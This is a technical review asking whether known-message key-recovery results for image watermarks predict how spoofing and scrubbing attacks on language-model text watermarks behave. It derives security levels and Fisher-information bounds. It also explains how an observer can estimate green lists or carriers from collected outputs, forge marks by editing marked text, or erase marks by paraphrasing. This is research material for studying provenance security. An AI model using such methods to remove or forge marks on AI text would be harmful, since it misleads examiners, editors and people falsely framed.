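# Key recovery from watermarked outputs: do known-message attacks on image watermarks predict the spoofing and scrubbing of language model watermarks?

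## Watermarks, keys, spoofing and scrubbing

A digital watermark is a slight change to a piece of content that people do not notice but that a detector with a secret key can find. Engineers began using watermarks in the late 1990s, when file-sharing networks and copied DVDs alarmed the owners of music and films. Digital cinemas and video platforms still use them to trace pirated copies to their source (Barni, Campisi et al., *Information Forensics and Security*, 2023). Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now also watermark text their models generate (Carmona, Irureta et al., *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, 2026), although OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes such marks as "early technologies with significant limitations".

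In the 2000s, researchers working on image watermarks calculated how quickly an observer could learn a watermark's secret by collecting marked images. Text watermarks also rely on a secret that stays the same across many outputs, so the older results might help predict attacks on them.

### How a mark gets into an image

The host is the content before marking, and the embedder is the software that adds the mark. With images, the host is usually a list of numbers extracted from the picture, such as the strengths of its coarse and fine patterns, rather than the raw pixels. *Watermarking Security Part One* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) describes embedding as three steps. The embedder extracts the numbers, mixes them with a secret signal, then reverses the extraction to produce an ordinary picture. The extraction step contains no secret, so anyone can perform it on a marked picture and get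 the same numbers the detector uses.

Outsiders lack the key, the secret that the embedder and the detector share. *Digital Watermarking Security* compares this arrangement to symmetric cryptography, in which the sender and receiver also share a secret.

Spread-spectrum watermarks matter most for the comparison with text. The embedder adds a weak secret pattern, called the carrier, across a large number of the host image's samples. No single sample changes enough for a viewer to see, but a detector that knows the carrier can find the watermark by adding up thousands of tiny agreements between the carrier and the image. To encode a message as well, the embedder adds the carrier for one value of a bit and subtracts it for the other.

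### How a mark gets into text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. Raschka (2026), in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, gives the example "The capital of Germany is", which becomes 785, 6722, 315, 9856, 374 before the model processes it. The model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the model picks the next token at random, weighted by those probabilities. This step is called sampling. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

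Many of these draws hardly matter to the reader. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), either "overcast" or "grey" works after "The weather today was cold and". A text watermark uses the key to bias or decide such choices, so the host here is the model's unmarked probabilities for the next token.

In the most widely studied design, the key (usually together with the last few tokens) selects part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the embedder makes the tokens on it a little more likely. Other designs leave the probabilities unchanged and use the key instead of ordinary randomness to choose each token. Anthropic, whose own watermark is of this kind, compares it to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves look random, but anyone who knows the digits can check the moves against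 them.

A watermark can be embedded only where the model has a real choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one second word is right once the model has written the first. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of the watermark than freer prose, and a text the model has only proofread may carry almost none.

### Detection and false alarms

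Watermark detection is statistical for both images and text. The detector measures how closely the content follows the key and tests whether chance could explain the result. Suppose that half of the vocabulary is green and a passage has 200 tokens. Human writing would contain about 100 green tokens. If each token were an independent coin toss, a count of 130 or more would occur in fewer than one in ten thousand passages.

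A detector's threshold is how large the excess must be before it flags content as watermarked. The choice of threshold sets the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked content that the detector wrongly flags. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a false-positive target of 1%, OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages. At that rate, ten thousand unmarked passages would produce about a hundred false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more marked passages. Longer passages ease this trade-off because they give the detector more choices to count.

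For anyone acting on a result, the false-positive rate matters more than the detection rate. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, remarked in August that Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate, although teachers and editors need one to judge how much weight to give the mark. In October Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's AI detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, when the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool. False positives can occur without any attack, so every figure on forgery should be reported with the detector's false-positive rate. If a detector has a 5% false-positive rate and a forger's texts pass 5% of the time, the forger has done no better than someone submitting ordinary unwatermarked text.

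According to Anthropic, even a correct detection of its watermark shows only that its model, Claude, was probably involved at some point. The company says the mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A missing mark does not show that a person wrote the text.

### Spoofing and scrubbing

Spoofing, which some papers call forgery, means producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. The blame may fall on the provider, if someone publishes abuse or dangerous advice that carries its mark, or on a person, such as a student whose own essay appears to come from a machine. The concern predates language models. When film companies hoped to use watermarks to identify customers who leaked their films, Doërr and Dugelay pointed out in *Collusion Issue in Video Watermarking* that forged marks could frame innocent customers.

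A spoofer can learn which tokens the key favours and then write new text that leans towards them. A spoofer who knows nothing about the key can instead take a text that the model wrote and change a few words so that it becomes false or offensive, leaving enough of the original for the mark to survive. Carmona and colleagues call this second method piggyback spoofing. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) likewise warns that third parties can attribute malicious content to a provider by editing marked text.

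Scrubbing, which other papers call erasure or removal, means altering marked text so that the detector no longer finds the mark. It harms readers who rely on the mark, such as an examiner or newspaper editor who takes machine-written text for a person's work because the detector found nothing. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that marks and detectors may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content marked as genuine. Scrubbing makes that worry more pressing wherever readers treat a clean result as proof that a person wrote the text.

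Scrubbing is also possible with or without the secret. Someone who knows the green lists can replace exactly the words that carry the mark, but someone who doesn't can still reword the whole text with a reasonable chance of removing it. Anthropic acknowledges that a rewrite replacing every word removes its mark, while light editing probably does not.

Carmona and colleagues say forgery is worse than scrubbing because it turns the watermark into false evidence. That seems right for a mark that people use to accuse someone. But scrubbing more directly defeats the purpose of a mark meant to keep undeclared machine text out of a newspaper or an exam.

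### Robustness and security

Engineers distinguish a watermark's robustness from its security. A robust watermark survives ordinary processing, such as compressing or resizing a picture or lightly editing a text. Kalker (2001), in *Considerations on watermarking security*, defined security as "the inability by unauthorized users to access" the hidden channel that a robust watermark creates. Cayre and colleagues specify that access means removing, reading or writing the hidden message.

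Cayre and colleagues reject intention as the way to distinguish security from robustness, because a person may compress an image to save space or to destroy the mark, and the compression is the same either way. Doërr and Dugelay give intention some weight but add a more useful test, the person's knowledge. They contrast a customer who blindly compresses a picture with an attacker who gathers a database of marked pictures to learn what they reveal about the marking process. They also note that robustness concerns only removal, while security also covers unauthorised detection, estimation, modification and writing.

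Both papers predate watermarks for language models, and their distinction between robustness and security is harder to apply to text. Machine paraphrasing is usually deliberate, yet the person doing it may know nothing about the key. If the test is what the attacker knows, a watermark removed by blind paraphrasing has failed on robustness, while one removed by someone who has worked out its green lists has failed on security. Papers on text watermarks often report both as "removal", so a reader who wants to know how much knowledge of the key helped the attacker has to separate them.

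Resistance to scrubbing can conflict with resistance to spoofing. Puccetti concludes that marks that survive heavy editing are open to spoofing, and that unforgeable marks are easy to scrub. His example of an unforgeable mark is digitally signed metadata, which anyone can delete from a file, so the example alone is weak evidence about watermarks. But Carmona and colleagues describe the same conflict in actual watermarks. A green list that rarely changes survives rewording, but it also gives an observer many chances to see its effects.

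The protection a watermark needs depends on its use. Doërr and Dugelay observe that when a watermark is used to trace leaked films, it does little harm if an outsider can read it, whereas covert communication fails once someone discovers that there is a hidden message. Watermarks on AI text mainly need protection against outsiders writing the mark (spoofing) or removing it (scrubbing).

### What the attacker already knows

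In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that nobody can realistically keep an encryption method secret for years. Security analysts have since assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key, an assumption known as Kerckhoffs's principle. The principle does not require designers to publish anything. Cayre and colleagues explain that analysts adopt it because nobody can measure how much protection hiding a method provides, so nobody should count on that protection.

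The assumption is nearly true of text watermarks. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all explained how their marks work, and Carmona and colleagues cite work showing that outsiders can identify even an undisclosed scheme from a few queries. The exact versions that Anthropic and OpenAI run are not public, but it would be unwise to rest a security claim on those missing details.

The watermark's security then depends on the key, which ordinary use can expose. A provider marks many outputs with the same key, and each carries a faint trace of it, so an observer who collects enough outputs can start to separate the trace from the host content. Cayre and colleagues count a watermark as perfectly secure only if its outputs reveal nothing about the key. For other watermarks, they define the security level as the number of observations needed to estimate the key accurately. This measure suits a field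 in which, as Doërr and Dugelay put it, protection is worth having when breaking it costs more than behaving legally.

For an observer, the key is any secret quantity that is enough to read, write or remove the mark. The provider's key may be a single secret number from which software generates everything else, but an observer does not need to recover that number. An estimate of the carrier is enough to tamper with a spread-spectrum image, and a fair approximation of the green lists is enough to shift a text toward or away from them.

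### Three meanings of "predict"

The image results that seem most relevant concern the known-message attack, in which the observer has a collection of marked images and knows the message hidden in each. Many text watermarks encode only that the text came from the model, so an observer who knows that every text in a collection is marked is in a similar position. Whether the image results predict how easily this observer can spoof or scrub a text watermark depends on how strictly we define "predict".

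The most demanding reading is that the observation counts carry over, so that the theory for images, applied to a text watermark's strength and the length of the texts, would give the number of texts a forger needs. Even without data, there are reasons to doubt this. Cayre and colleagues illustrate their method with hosts that follow a bell curve, whereas a language model's host is a set of probabilities over a fixed vocabulary, and those probabilities change with every word. It is also unclear whether one observation in text is a token, a passage, or one appearance of a particular context.

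A weaker claim is that the theory's ranking of designs carries over to language models even if its numbers do not, so that a design predicted to leak more about its key is easier to spoof. Published comparisons of several watermarks under the same attack can test this. The ranking might also hold for spoofing but fail for scrubbing, because a paraphraser does not need the key.

Last, the method of reasoning may be all that carries over from images to text. That method is to identify the secret, specify what the observer sees, and work out how much each observation reveals. It could carry over even if the counts and the rankings do not. It is also the easiest claim to make trivially true, since almost any secret leaks if its owner uses it often enough. To count as a prediction, the reasoning would have to identify in advance which feature of a text watermark controls the leak, and experiments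 that vary that feature would have to confirm it.

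## How watermark security is measured

Cayre and colleagues measure a watermark's security by the number of observations needed to estimate the key. They borrowed this measure from cryptography, applying to marked content Claude Shannon's question of how much an eavesdropper learns about an encryption key from each coded message. The more an attacker learns about the key from each piece of marked content, the lower the security level.

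The measure counts only what the observer collects, so it leaves out attackers who submit altered images to the detector and learn from each answer. Cayre and colleagues mention this threat, called the oracle attack, and note that against an ordinary spread-spectrum watermark it takes about as many tries as the carrier has samples. A watermark can therefore score well on their measure and still be weak if its owner lets the public query the detector.

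### What the observer holds

A security level means little unless we specify what the observer has seen. Cayre and colleagues therefore classify attacks on watermarks by the data available to the attacker, as Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had done for ciphers.

In a watermarked-only attack, the observer has only marked content. In a known-message attack, the observer also knows the message hidden in each piece. This attack is plausible because the message is often easy to guess. For example, a copyright mark may contain the author's name, and a copy-protection mark may contain the film's copying status.

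In a known-original attack, the observer has marked pieces together with their unmarked originals. These pairs may reveal something about the key, which the observer can use against other content marked with the same key. The observer has no need to clean the marked copies, since the originals are already available. The paper's example is old films, which studios first released without protection and later sold on marked DVDs.

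Cayre and colleagues leave other situations for later study. In one, an observer has only a poor version of the original, such as a thumbnail or a trailer. In another, customers pool several copies of one film, each carrying a different message.

### Counting the keys that remain

If the key comes from a finite list, entropy measures how uncertain the observer is about it. A key chosen at random from 1,024 equally likely possibilities has an entropy of 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. Shannon used the term equivocation for the uncertainty that remains after the observer has seen some data:

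H(K | O) = H(K) − I(K; O)

The equivocation is H(K|O) = H(K) − I(K; O), where H(K) is the entropy of the key, O is everything observed, and I(K; O) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the observations reveal about the key. More observations can lower the equivocation but never raise it. The unicity distance is the number of observations at which the equivocation reaches zero, leaving only one possible key. Cayre and colleagues use it as the security level for keys of this kind.

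A simple watermark that overwrites bits illustrates the idea. The embedder first turns an image into a string of bits, for instance by recording which of each pair of frequency strengths is larger. The key is an ordered list of positions in the string. The embedder writes the first bit of the message at the first listed position, the second bit at the second, and so on. For example, if the string is 01001011, the message is 1101 and the key is 2, 8, 5, 3, the embedder writes 1, 1, 0 and 1 at positions 2, 8, 5 and 3, and the marked string is 01100011. The detector reads the message by looking up the same positions in the same order.

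In the paper's larger example, the host has 512 bits and the key is an ordered list of 64 secret positions. The number of possible lists gives the key an entropy of about 570 bits.

#### Marked copies alone

Suppose the observer has only marked strings, and both the host bits and the messages are random. Every marked string then looks like 512 coin tosses, whatever the key is, so even a million strings would reveal nothing about the key. The equivocation stays at 570 bits and the security level is infinite.

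Cayre and colleagues call this property perfect covering, meaning that seeing the marked content does not change the odds of any particular watermark signal. It is possible only if the host is at least as unpredictable as the watermark signal. The host hides the signal much as a key hides an encrypted message, and Shannon's corresponding condition for perfect encryption is that the key be at least as unpredictable as the message.

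The infinite security level depends on the message changing from one piece to the next. If the message is fixed, the bits at the secret positions stay the same while the others vary, so an observer can identify those positions. Cayre and colleagues warn that this could threaten a film marked with its buyer's serial number, because the embedder repeats the number in successive blocks of video. Text watermarks that signal only that a model was involved also lack a changing message, so the infinite level does not indicate how secure they are.

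#### Known messages

An observer who knows the messages can narrow down the key quickly. The true position of the first message bit always holds the right value. Any other position holds it by luck half the time, so each further piece rules out about half of the false candidates. After n pieces, an average of 1 + 511/2ⁿ candidates remain for each secret position. The equivocation for the whole key is then at most about

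64 · log₂(1 + 511/2ⁿ) bits.

The formula gives these values:

| Marked pieces with known messages | Average candidates for each secret position | Approximate upper limit on equivocation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 576 |
| 3 | 64.9 | 385 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 203 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 64 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 15 | 1.02 | 1.4 |

The table starts at 576 bits rather than 570 because the formula treats the 64 positions as independent choices, although the embedder never uses the same position twice.

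Cayre and colleagues give the security level as log₂ 512, or nine pieces, using an approximation from Shannon. Nine pieces do not guarantee recovery of the key, because each secret position still has about one false candidate on average, and as much as 64 bits of uncertainty may remain. By fifteen pieces, about one false candidate remains across the entire key. The security level is better understood as a scale, since an observer with far fewer pieces knows little about the key and one with somewhat more knows nearly all of it.

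Once the key is known in full, the observer can do anything its owner can, including reading, erasing, changing and writing messages.

#### Known originals

An observer who has the originals can compare each marked string with its unmarked version, and every difference reveals a secret position. Only about half of the secret positions differ in any one pair, because a message bit often matches the bit already there. On average, the first pair reveals 32 of the 64 positions, the second reveals 16 more, and only one remains hidden after six pairs. Cayre and colleagues take log₂ 64, or six pairs, as the security level in this case.

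But the comparison never reveals the order of the positions. They can be arranged in 64! ways, so about 296 bits of uncertainty remain however many pairs the observer collects. Because the equivocation never reaches zero, the unicity distance does not, strictly speaking, exist here.

An observer who knows the 64 positions but not their order can erase the message by scrambling the bits there, and can tell whether two pieces carry the same message. The observer cannot read or write a message, because both require the order.

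In this example, the observer can erase every mark made with the key even though more than half of the original uncertainty remains. Equivocation alone therefore does not fully measure the danger, because the harm an observer can do depends on which part of the secret is still unknown as well as on how many bits are missing. Erasing and forging can also require different knowledge of the same key, so a single security level may not describe both.

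### Keys made of continuous numbers

The secret that an observer tries to recover from a spread-spectrum watermark is its carriers, rather than the seed, the starting number from which software generates them. The carriers are lists of real numbers, which the observer can estimate more and more closely but never exactly.

Entropy does not work as a measure of uncertainty for such keys, because the version for continuous quantities can be zero or negative even when the observer is still uncertain. For example, a number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 has a continuous entropy of 0 bits, and one uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5 has an entropy of −1 bit. An equivocation of zero therefore does not mean that the observer knows the key, and the unicity distance loses its meaning.

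Mutual information avoids this problem because it measures the change in uncertainty rather than the uncertainty itself. Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González (2005) used it to build a framework for watermarking security, which they applied to spread-spectrum marks. They also found links between their measure and the one Cayre's group chose. *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking Security* (Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2009) again used information theory to quantify how hard it is to estimate the secret.

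Cayre and colleagues chose Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much data reveal about an unknown quantity. Shifting one number in the carrier slightly could make the observed images less likely. The larger this drop in likelihood, the more precisely the images determine the number, and the higher the Fisher information.

The formal definition uses the slope of the log-probability. Let θ be the list of unknown numbers and p(o; θ) the probability density of an observation o. Then

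ψ = ∇ log p(o; θ), and FIM(θ) = E[ψψᵀ].

The gradient ∇ gives the rate at which the log-probability changes with each number in θ, and E is the average over possible observations. The result is a table of numbers called the Fisher information matrix. When θ is a single number, the matrix reduces to the average squared slope of the log-probability.

The Cramér-Rao bound states that an unbiased estimator, one whose errors average out to zero, cannot have a variance smaller than the inverse of the Fisher information. Doubling the information therefore halves the smallest variance the bound allows.

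Information from independent observations adds up, so security can be measured by the number of observations an attacker needs. Cayre and colleagues consider an embedder that adds the same pattern to every image, as it might when the mark signals only its own presence. Assume that the host samples are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². The host then acts as noise that obscures the pattern. After n images, the Fisher information about one sample of the pattern is n/σ², so the variance of the estimate is at least σ²/n. If the host variance is 100, the typical error in each sample is at least 1 after 100 images, and reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 10,000 images.

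The security level for a continuous key comes from this rate of improvement. Cayre and colleagues define it as

N* = n · tr(FIM⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, adds up the error limits for all the unknown numbers. The smallest possible total squared error is then N*/n. The value of N* depends on the host, the strength of the watermark and what the observer holds. If N* is 1,000, then 1,000 observations bring the limit down to 1, and 10,000 bring it down to 0.1.

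The paper uses the same name and symbol for both kinds of security level but acknowledges that their definitions differ. The nine pieces in the substitution example measure how fast a finite list of candidates shrinks, while the N* of a spread-spectrum watermark measures how fast an error shrinks without ever reaching zero. Comparing the two numbers directly would be a mistake, and the same caution applies to any number calculated for text.

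The Cramér-Rao bound also describes the best an observer could do with a given amount of data, but not how to do it or how much computing it would take. Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking security part two*, treat computing power separately, again following Shannon. A low security level means that the data contain enough information to estimate the key, though extracting it may still take a lot of computing.

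### Keys that are close enough

The measures so far describe how accurately an observer knows the key, but not how accurately the observer needs to know it. Decrypting a message requires the exact key, since a key with one wrong bit should produce gibberish, but an approximate key can be enough to attack a watermark.

*Watermarking Is Not Cryptography* (Cox, Doërr and Furon, 2006) shows that a spread-spectrum carrier of n samples, each plus or minus one, is much easier to guess than an n-bit encryption key, because an attacker doesn't need to get every sample right. Practical studies had found that an attacker can remove the mark, and keep the picture looking good, with an estimate whose correlation with the true carrier is only 0.4. That means getting about 70% of the samples right, when pure guessing gets 50%. Cox and colleagues calculate that a random guess, made without seeing any marked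 images, is this good with a probability of about 2 to the power −0.12n. A carrier of 256 samples is therefore about as hard to guess as a 31-bit key, which a computer can search quickly.

In *A New Measure of Watermarking Security* (2013), Patrick Bas and Teddy Furon based a security measure on this point. They objected that earlier work had considered only the embedding process, "which is half of the watermarking scheme". An attacker's success also depends on the detector. If the detector accepts marks made or read with a slightly wrong key, the attacker doesn't need the exact key.

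Bas and Furon (2012), in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, define a set of equivalent keys for each true key. A key belongs to the set if it detects the true key's watermark with at least a chosen reliability, such as 95% of the time. Let P be the probability that the attacker's guess falls in this set. The effective key length is

ℓ = −log₂ P.

If one guess in 1,024 works, the effective key length is 10 bits, however long the nominal key is. Bas and Furon describe a watermark whose effective key length is only one bit. It hides a bit by rounding a number onto one of two interleaved grids, and the key is a secret shift of the grids. A guess within a quarter of a grid step of the true shift is close enough to read the bit, so a random guess works half the time.

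They add that the same definition works for keys that can embed a mark the true detector will accept. This version is more relevant to spoofing, since a forger only needs the mark to pass, whether or not it comes from the right key.

#### The 128-bit result

Bas and Furon applied the measure to Broken Arrows, the watermark that contestants tried to defeat in BOWS-2, a contest that opened in 2007. Researchers still compare newer watermarks with it, as the title of *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) suggests. The Broken Arrows detector represents an image as a point in 256-dimensional space and checks whether the point lies close enough to any of 30 secret directions.

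Using 10,000 marked images, they estimated that guessing one of these directions closely enough was about as hard as guessing a 35-bit key. Guessing all 30 would be harder than guessing a 1,050-bit key. But the contest software generated the directions from a 128-bit seed, which would be easier to guess. They therefore concluded that the effective key length was 128 bits, long enough to rule out success by blind guessing.

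That figure applies only to an attacker who has seen no marked images. Bas and Furon also simulated Broken Arrows and a related watermark on much smaller hosts of 128 samples each. The effective key length exceeded 100 bits when the marks were weak enough and the attacker had no observations, but it fell sharply once the attacker could study marked content. Neither watermark carries a message beyond its own presence, so the attacker had no further message to learn. A claim of "128-bit security" for a watermark is therefore nearly meaningless unless it also states how many outputs the attacker has seen.

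Bas, Furon and Cayre (2012), in *Practical Key Length of Watermarking Systems*, also found that the practical key length of spread-spectrum and grid-based watermarks quickly falls to zero bits per symbol when the attacker knows the hidden messages. A length of zero means that the attacker's first guess at the key is good enough.

#### Robustness and the length of the seed

Robustness and security often conflict in watermarking, but a designer can sometimes improve both. *Practical Key Length of Watermarking Systems* finds a trade-off between robustness and effective key length, since a detector that tolerates damage to the image may also tolerate errors in the key. But of the two designs that Bas and Furon simulated, the one that better resisted added noise also had the longer effective key. They explain that the other design, Broken Arrows, pushes marked images closer to the secret direction,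 so the images can still be detected with a wider range of wrong directions.

A longer seed does not necessarily make a watermark more secure. Bas and Furon (2012), in *Are 128 Bits Long Keys Possible in Watermarking?*, reject the idea that effective key length grows in proportion to the seed. The seed's length sets only an upper limit on effective key length, which depends on the watermark's robustness, how the embedder and detector work, and what the attacker has observed.

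### Where to draw the line

Researchers still measure the security of image watermarks by counting observations, but some now use a different threshold. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) studies watermarks hidden in the random noise that an image generator starts from. It measures security by the number of marked images a given estimation method needs to do better than guessing the key. Two published watermarks, Gaussian Shading and PRC, fail after one image because neither uses a secret key to conceal the pattern it embeds.

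*Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) defines a watermark as secure up to a given number of images if an attacker who has collected that many can spoof it no better than chance. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) measures experimentally how often forgeries succeed as the forger collects more watermarked samples.

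These newer definitions identify the point at which the attacker begins to benefit, whereas the level defined by Cayre and colleagues indicates roughly how many observations an accurate estimate needs. The two numbers can differ greatly. In the substitution example with known messages, the first piece rules out half of the false candidates, so under a strict reading of the newer definitions the scheme fails after one observation rather than nine.

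Counting observations doesn't account for an attacker who can forge a mark without learning the key. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* gives the example of altering an image so that the detector's feature extractor produces the same numbers as for a genuinely marked image. The paper treats this as a separate problem, adversarial robustness, and criticizes current research for usually conflating it with security.

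## Known-message attacks on spread-spectrum image watermarks

Spread spectrum began as a military radio technique in the Second World War. Spreading a weak signal over a wide band of frequencies made it hard to jam or even notice. Engineers later adopted the idea for watermarks, and Cayre and colleagues used it as their main example of a watermark whose key consists of continuous numbers. Their known-message result takes a few steps to derive.

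### The spread-spectrum model

The embedder extracts a list of numbers x from the image and turns it into a marked list y:

y = x + (γ/√Nc) · Σ a(l)·u(l), summed over l = 1, …, Nc.

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the host, a list of Nv samples.
- u(1) to u(Nc) are the carriers, secret patterns that are each as long as the host. The embedder uses the same carriers in every image.
- Nc is the number of carriers, which is also the number of bits in the message.
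- a(l) is the symbol for the l-th bit, +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1. The symbols change whenever the message changes.
- γ is the embedding strength. Dividing it by √Nc keeps the mark's total power the same however many carriers share it.

Suppose the host is (6, −3, −4, 2) and the two carriers are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). To hide the message 01, the embedder subtracts the second carrier from the first, which gives (0, 2, −2, 0), and adds the scaled result to the host. If the scaling factor γ/√Nc is 1, the marked list is (6, −1, −6, 2).

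The detector multiplies the marked list by each carrier, sample by sample, and adds up the products. The totals are 9 and −1, so it reads a 0, then a 1. The unmarked host would have given totals of 5 and 3, both positive.

With only four samples, the host could easily have masked the mark. Over thousands of samples, the host's contributions largely cancel, while the mark's add up. The carriers are also orthogonal, meaning that if you multiply any two of them sample by sample, the products sum to zero, so one bit doesn't interfere with the reading of another.

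Researchers usually express a watermark's strength as a watermark-to-content ratio in decibels. At −20 dB, the watermark has a hundredth of the host image's power, so its samples are typically a tenth the size of the host's.

### Why the carriers are the key

Cayre and colleagues define the key as the carriers, because anyone who has them can access the hidden channel without the seed. Many people think of the seed as the key, since it generates the carriers and so also gives access.

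This choice means the designer has to protect the carriers themselves. A good random generator with a long seed prevents anyone from finding the carriers by trying seeds, but an observer can still measure them in the images, because every marked image contains them.

### What known messages reveal

In the known-message attack, the observer has n marked images and knows all the symbols in each. Cayre and colleagues assume that the images are independent of one another, and that the host samples are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance σx². Write yⱼ for the j-th marked image, xⱼ for its host and aⱼ(l) for its symbols. The log-probability of the whole collection is then

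log L = constant − (1/2σx²) · Σⱼ ‖yⱼ − (γ/√Nc) · Σ aⱼ(l)·u(l)‖².

The double bars mean the sum of the squared samples. The expression inside them is the marked image minus its mark, which is the host. The slope of the log-probability with respect to one carrier is therefore

∂ log L / ∂u(l) = (γ / (σx²·√Nc)) · Σⱼ aⱼ(l)·xⱼ.

Fisher information is the average of the products of these slopes. For a single sample of a single carrier, squaring the slope gives γ²/(σx⁴·Nc) times the average square of a sum of n host samples, each multiplied by +1 or −1. That average is n·σx², so the information is

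n · γ² / (Nc·σx²).

The matrix also contains terms that link different carriers, and each depends on the sum of aⱼ(l)·aⱼ(k) over the images. When the messages vary at random, this sum has as many positive as negative terms on average, so it becomes negligible compared with n as the collection grows. The information matrix then approaches n·γ²/(Nc·σx²) times the identity matrix, so uncertainty about one carrier no longer affects the estimate of another.

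Each further image adds the same amount of information. Cayre and colleagues take the inverse of that amount as the security level:

N* = Nc·σx² / γ².

The leak is steady because the observer can flip the sign of every image in which a given symbol is known to be negative, so that symbol's carrier always points the same way. The host images and the other carriers point in varying directions, so they average out as the collection grows.

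The level is inversely proportional to the square of the embedding strength, so halving the mark's amplitude quadruples the level. Doubling the number of carriers doubles the level, because each carrier then gets half the power. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Carriers | Watermark-to-content ratio | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 dB | 100 |
| 8 | −20 dB | 800 |
| 16 | −20 dB | 1,600 |
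| 8 | −26 dB (half the amplitude) | about 3,200 |
| 8 | −30 dB | 8,000 |

A designer can therefore increase security by making the mark fainter or by carrying more bits at the same total power, but both changes also make each bit harder for the legitimate detector to read.

### What a level of 800 means

To interpret the number, we need to know how large a carrier is, but the paper's conventions are not quite consistent. Cayre and colleagues give each carrier a length of 1, so the squares of its Nv samples add up to 1. They also give the watermark-to-content ratio as γ²σa²/σx², where σa² is the variance of the symbols and equals 1 for ±1 symbols. But with carriers of length 1, the mark's total power of γ² is spread over all Nv samples, so the ratio per sample would be γ²/(Nv·σx²).

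The printed ratio is correct if the squares of a carrier's samples average 1 rather than sum to 1. The security level N* then means that, after n images, the squared error in the estimated carriers is at least N*/n times the carriers' power. This bound doesn't depend on the host's length, because a longer host means more carrier samples to estimate, but each image also supplies a measurement of every one of them.

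Unit-norm carriers give the same answer if the calculation uses the true ratio per sample. Mixing the two conventions would introduce an erroneous factor equal to the host length. For example, with a host of 10,000 samples, unit-norm carriers and γ²/σx² = 0.01, the mark would be at −60 dB rather than −20 dB.

The formula also differs slightly from the general definition of the security level for continuous keys. That definition adds up the error limits for all Nv·Nc unknown numbers, while Cayre and colleagues give the rate for just one. The rate for one is more useful because the sum would grow with the size of the image even if the attack became no harder.

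So with eight carriers at −20 dB and 800 images, the smallest possible error in estimating a carrier has the same power as the carrier, and the estimate's correlation with the true carrier is about 0.7. With 8,000 images, the error falls to a tenth of the carrier's power and the correlation rises to about 0.95.

A mark can become vulnerable before the collection reaches its security level. A correlation of 0.4 can be enough to remove the mark, and an observer reaches that well before 0.7. The bound also treats each carrier sample as an arbitrary number. If the designer draws the samples only from +1 and −1, an observer who knows this can round the estimates and correct many of the errors.

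### When knowing the message is not enough

The derivation requires the symbols, which can't always be determined from the message alone. In plain spread spectrum, each bit determines its symbol. Some later designs, called side-informed, use the original image to set how strongly each carrier is added, so their symbols are real numbers that depend on both the message and the image.

Cayre and colleagues include such designs in their general model but leave them out of the known-message result. They warn that the attack may fail against these designs because the observer still does not know the symbols.

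The derivation assumes that host samples are independent. Neighbouring samples in real images are usually related, but Cayre and colleagues say that the derivation can be adapted to such hosts. They add that designers often give the mark the same statistical structure as the host, which makes it more robust. A single change of coordinates then makes the samples of both the mark and the host independent.

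### When every image carries the same mark

A constant mark, the same signal w in every image, can show that a mark is present or provide a template that helps the detector realign a rotated or resized picture. The observer then has no symbols to find out. If the host follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix R, which records how strongly each pair of samples varies together, the log-probability of n images is

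log L = constant − ½ · Σⱼ (yⱼ − w)ᵀ R⁻¹ (yⱼ − w).

Differentiating the square produces a factor of 2 that cancels the ½, so the slope is Σⱼ R⁻¹(yⱼ − w) and the Fisher information is n·R⁻¹. The conference paper keeps the ½ in the slope, so it gives (n/4)·R⁻¹.

The printed version cannot be right. Suppose the host samples are independent with variance σx². The average of n marked images is then an unbiased estimate of w, with variance σx²/n per sample. If the information were only n/(4σx²), no unbiased estimate could have a variance below 4σx²/n, which is four times the variance of the average. With the extra ¼, estimating a constant mark would seem to require four times as many images as it does.

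The correct version agrees with the known-message formula for a single carrier. At −20 dB both give a level of 100, because an observer who knows the carrier's sign in each image can negate images where needed so that the carrier has the same sign in all of them.

The assumption that the host has mean zero matters more when the mark is constant. When messages vary, the sign flips cancel any fixed part of the host along with the rest. With a constant mark, the average contains the mark plus whatever else the marked images have in common. An observer who does not know that common part needs unmarked images of the same kind for comparison.

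### When the messages are unknown

An observer who has only marked images must estimate both the symbols and the carriers. The images still leak information, however. Cayre and colleagues show that spread spectrum lacks perfect covering, because each mark shifts the centre of the marked image's distribution.

When they added the unknown symbols to the calculation, however, the Fisher information matrix became singular. It therefore has no inverse, and the usual error bound does not exist. Some changes to the unknowns leave the marked images exactly the same, so an attacker cannot detect those changes with any amount of data.

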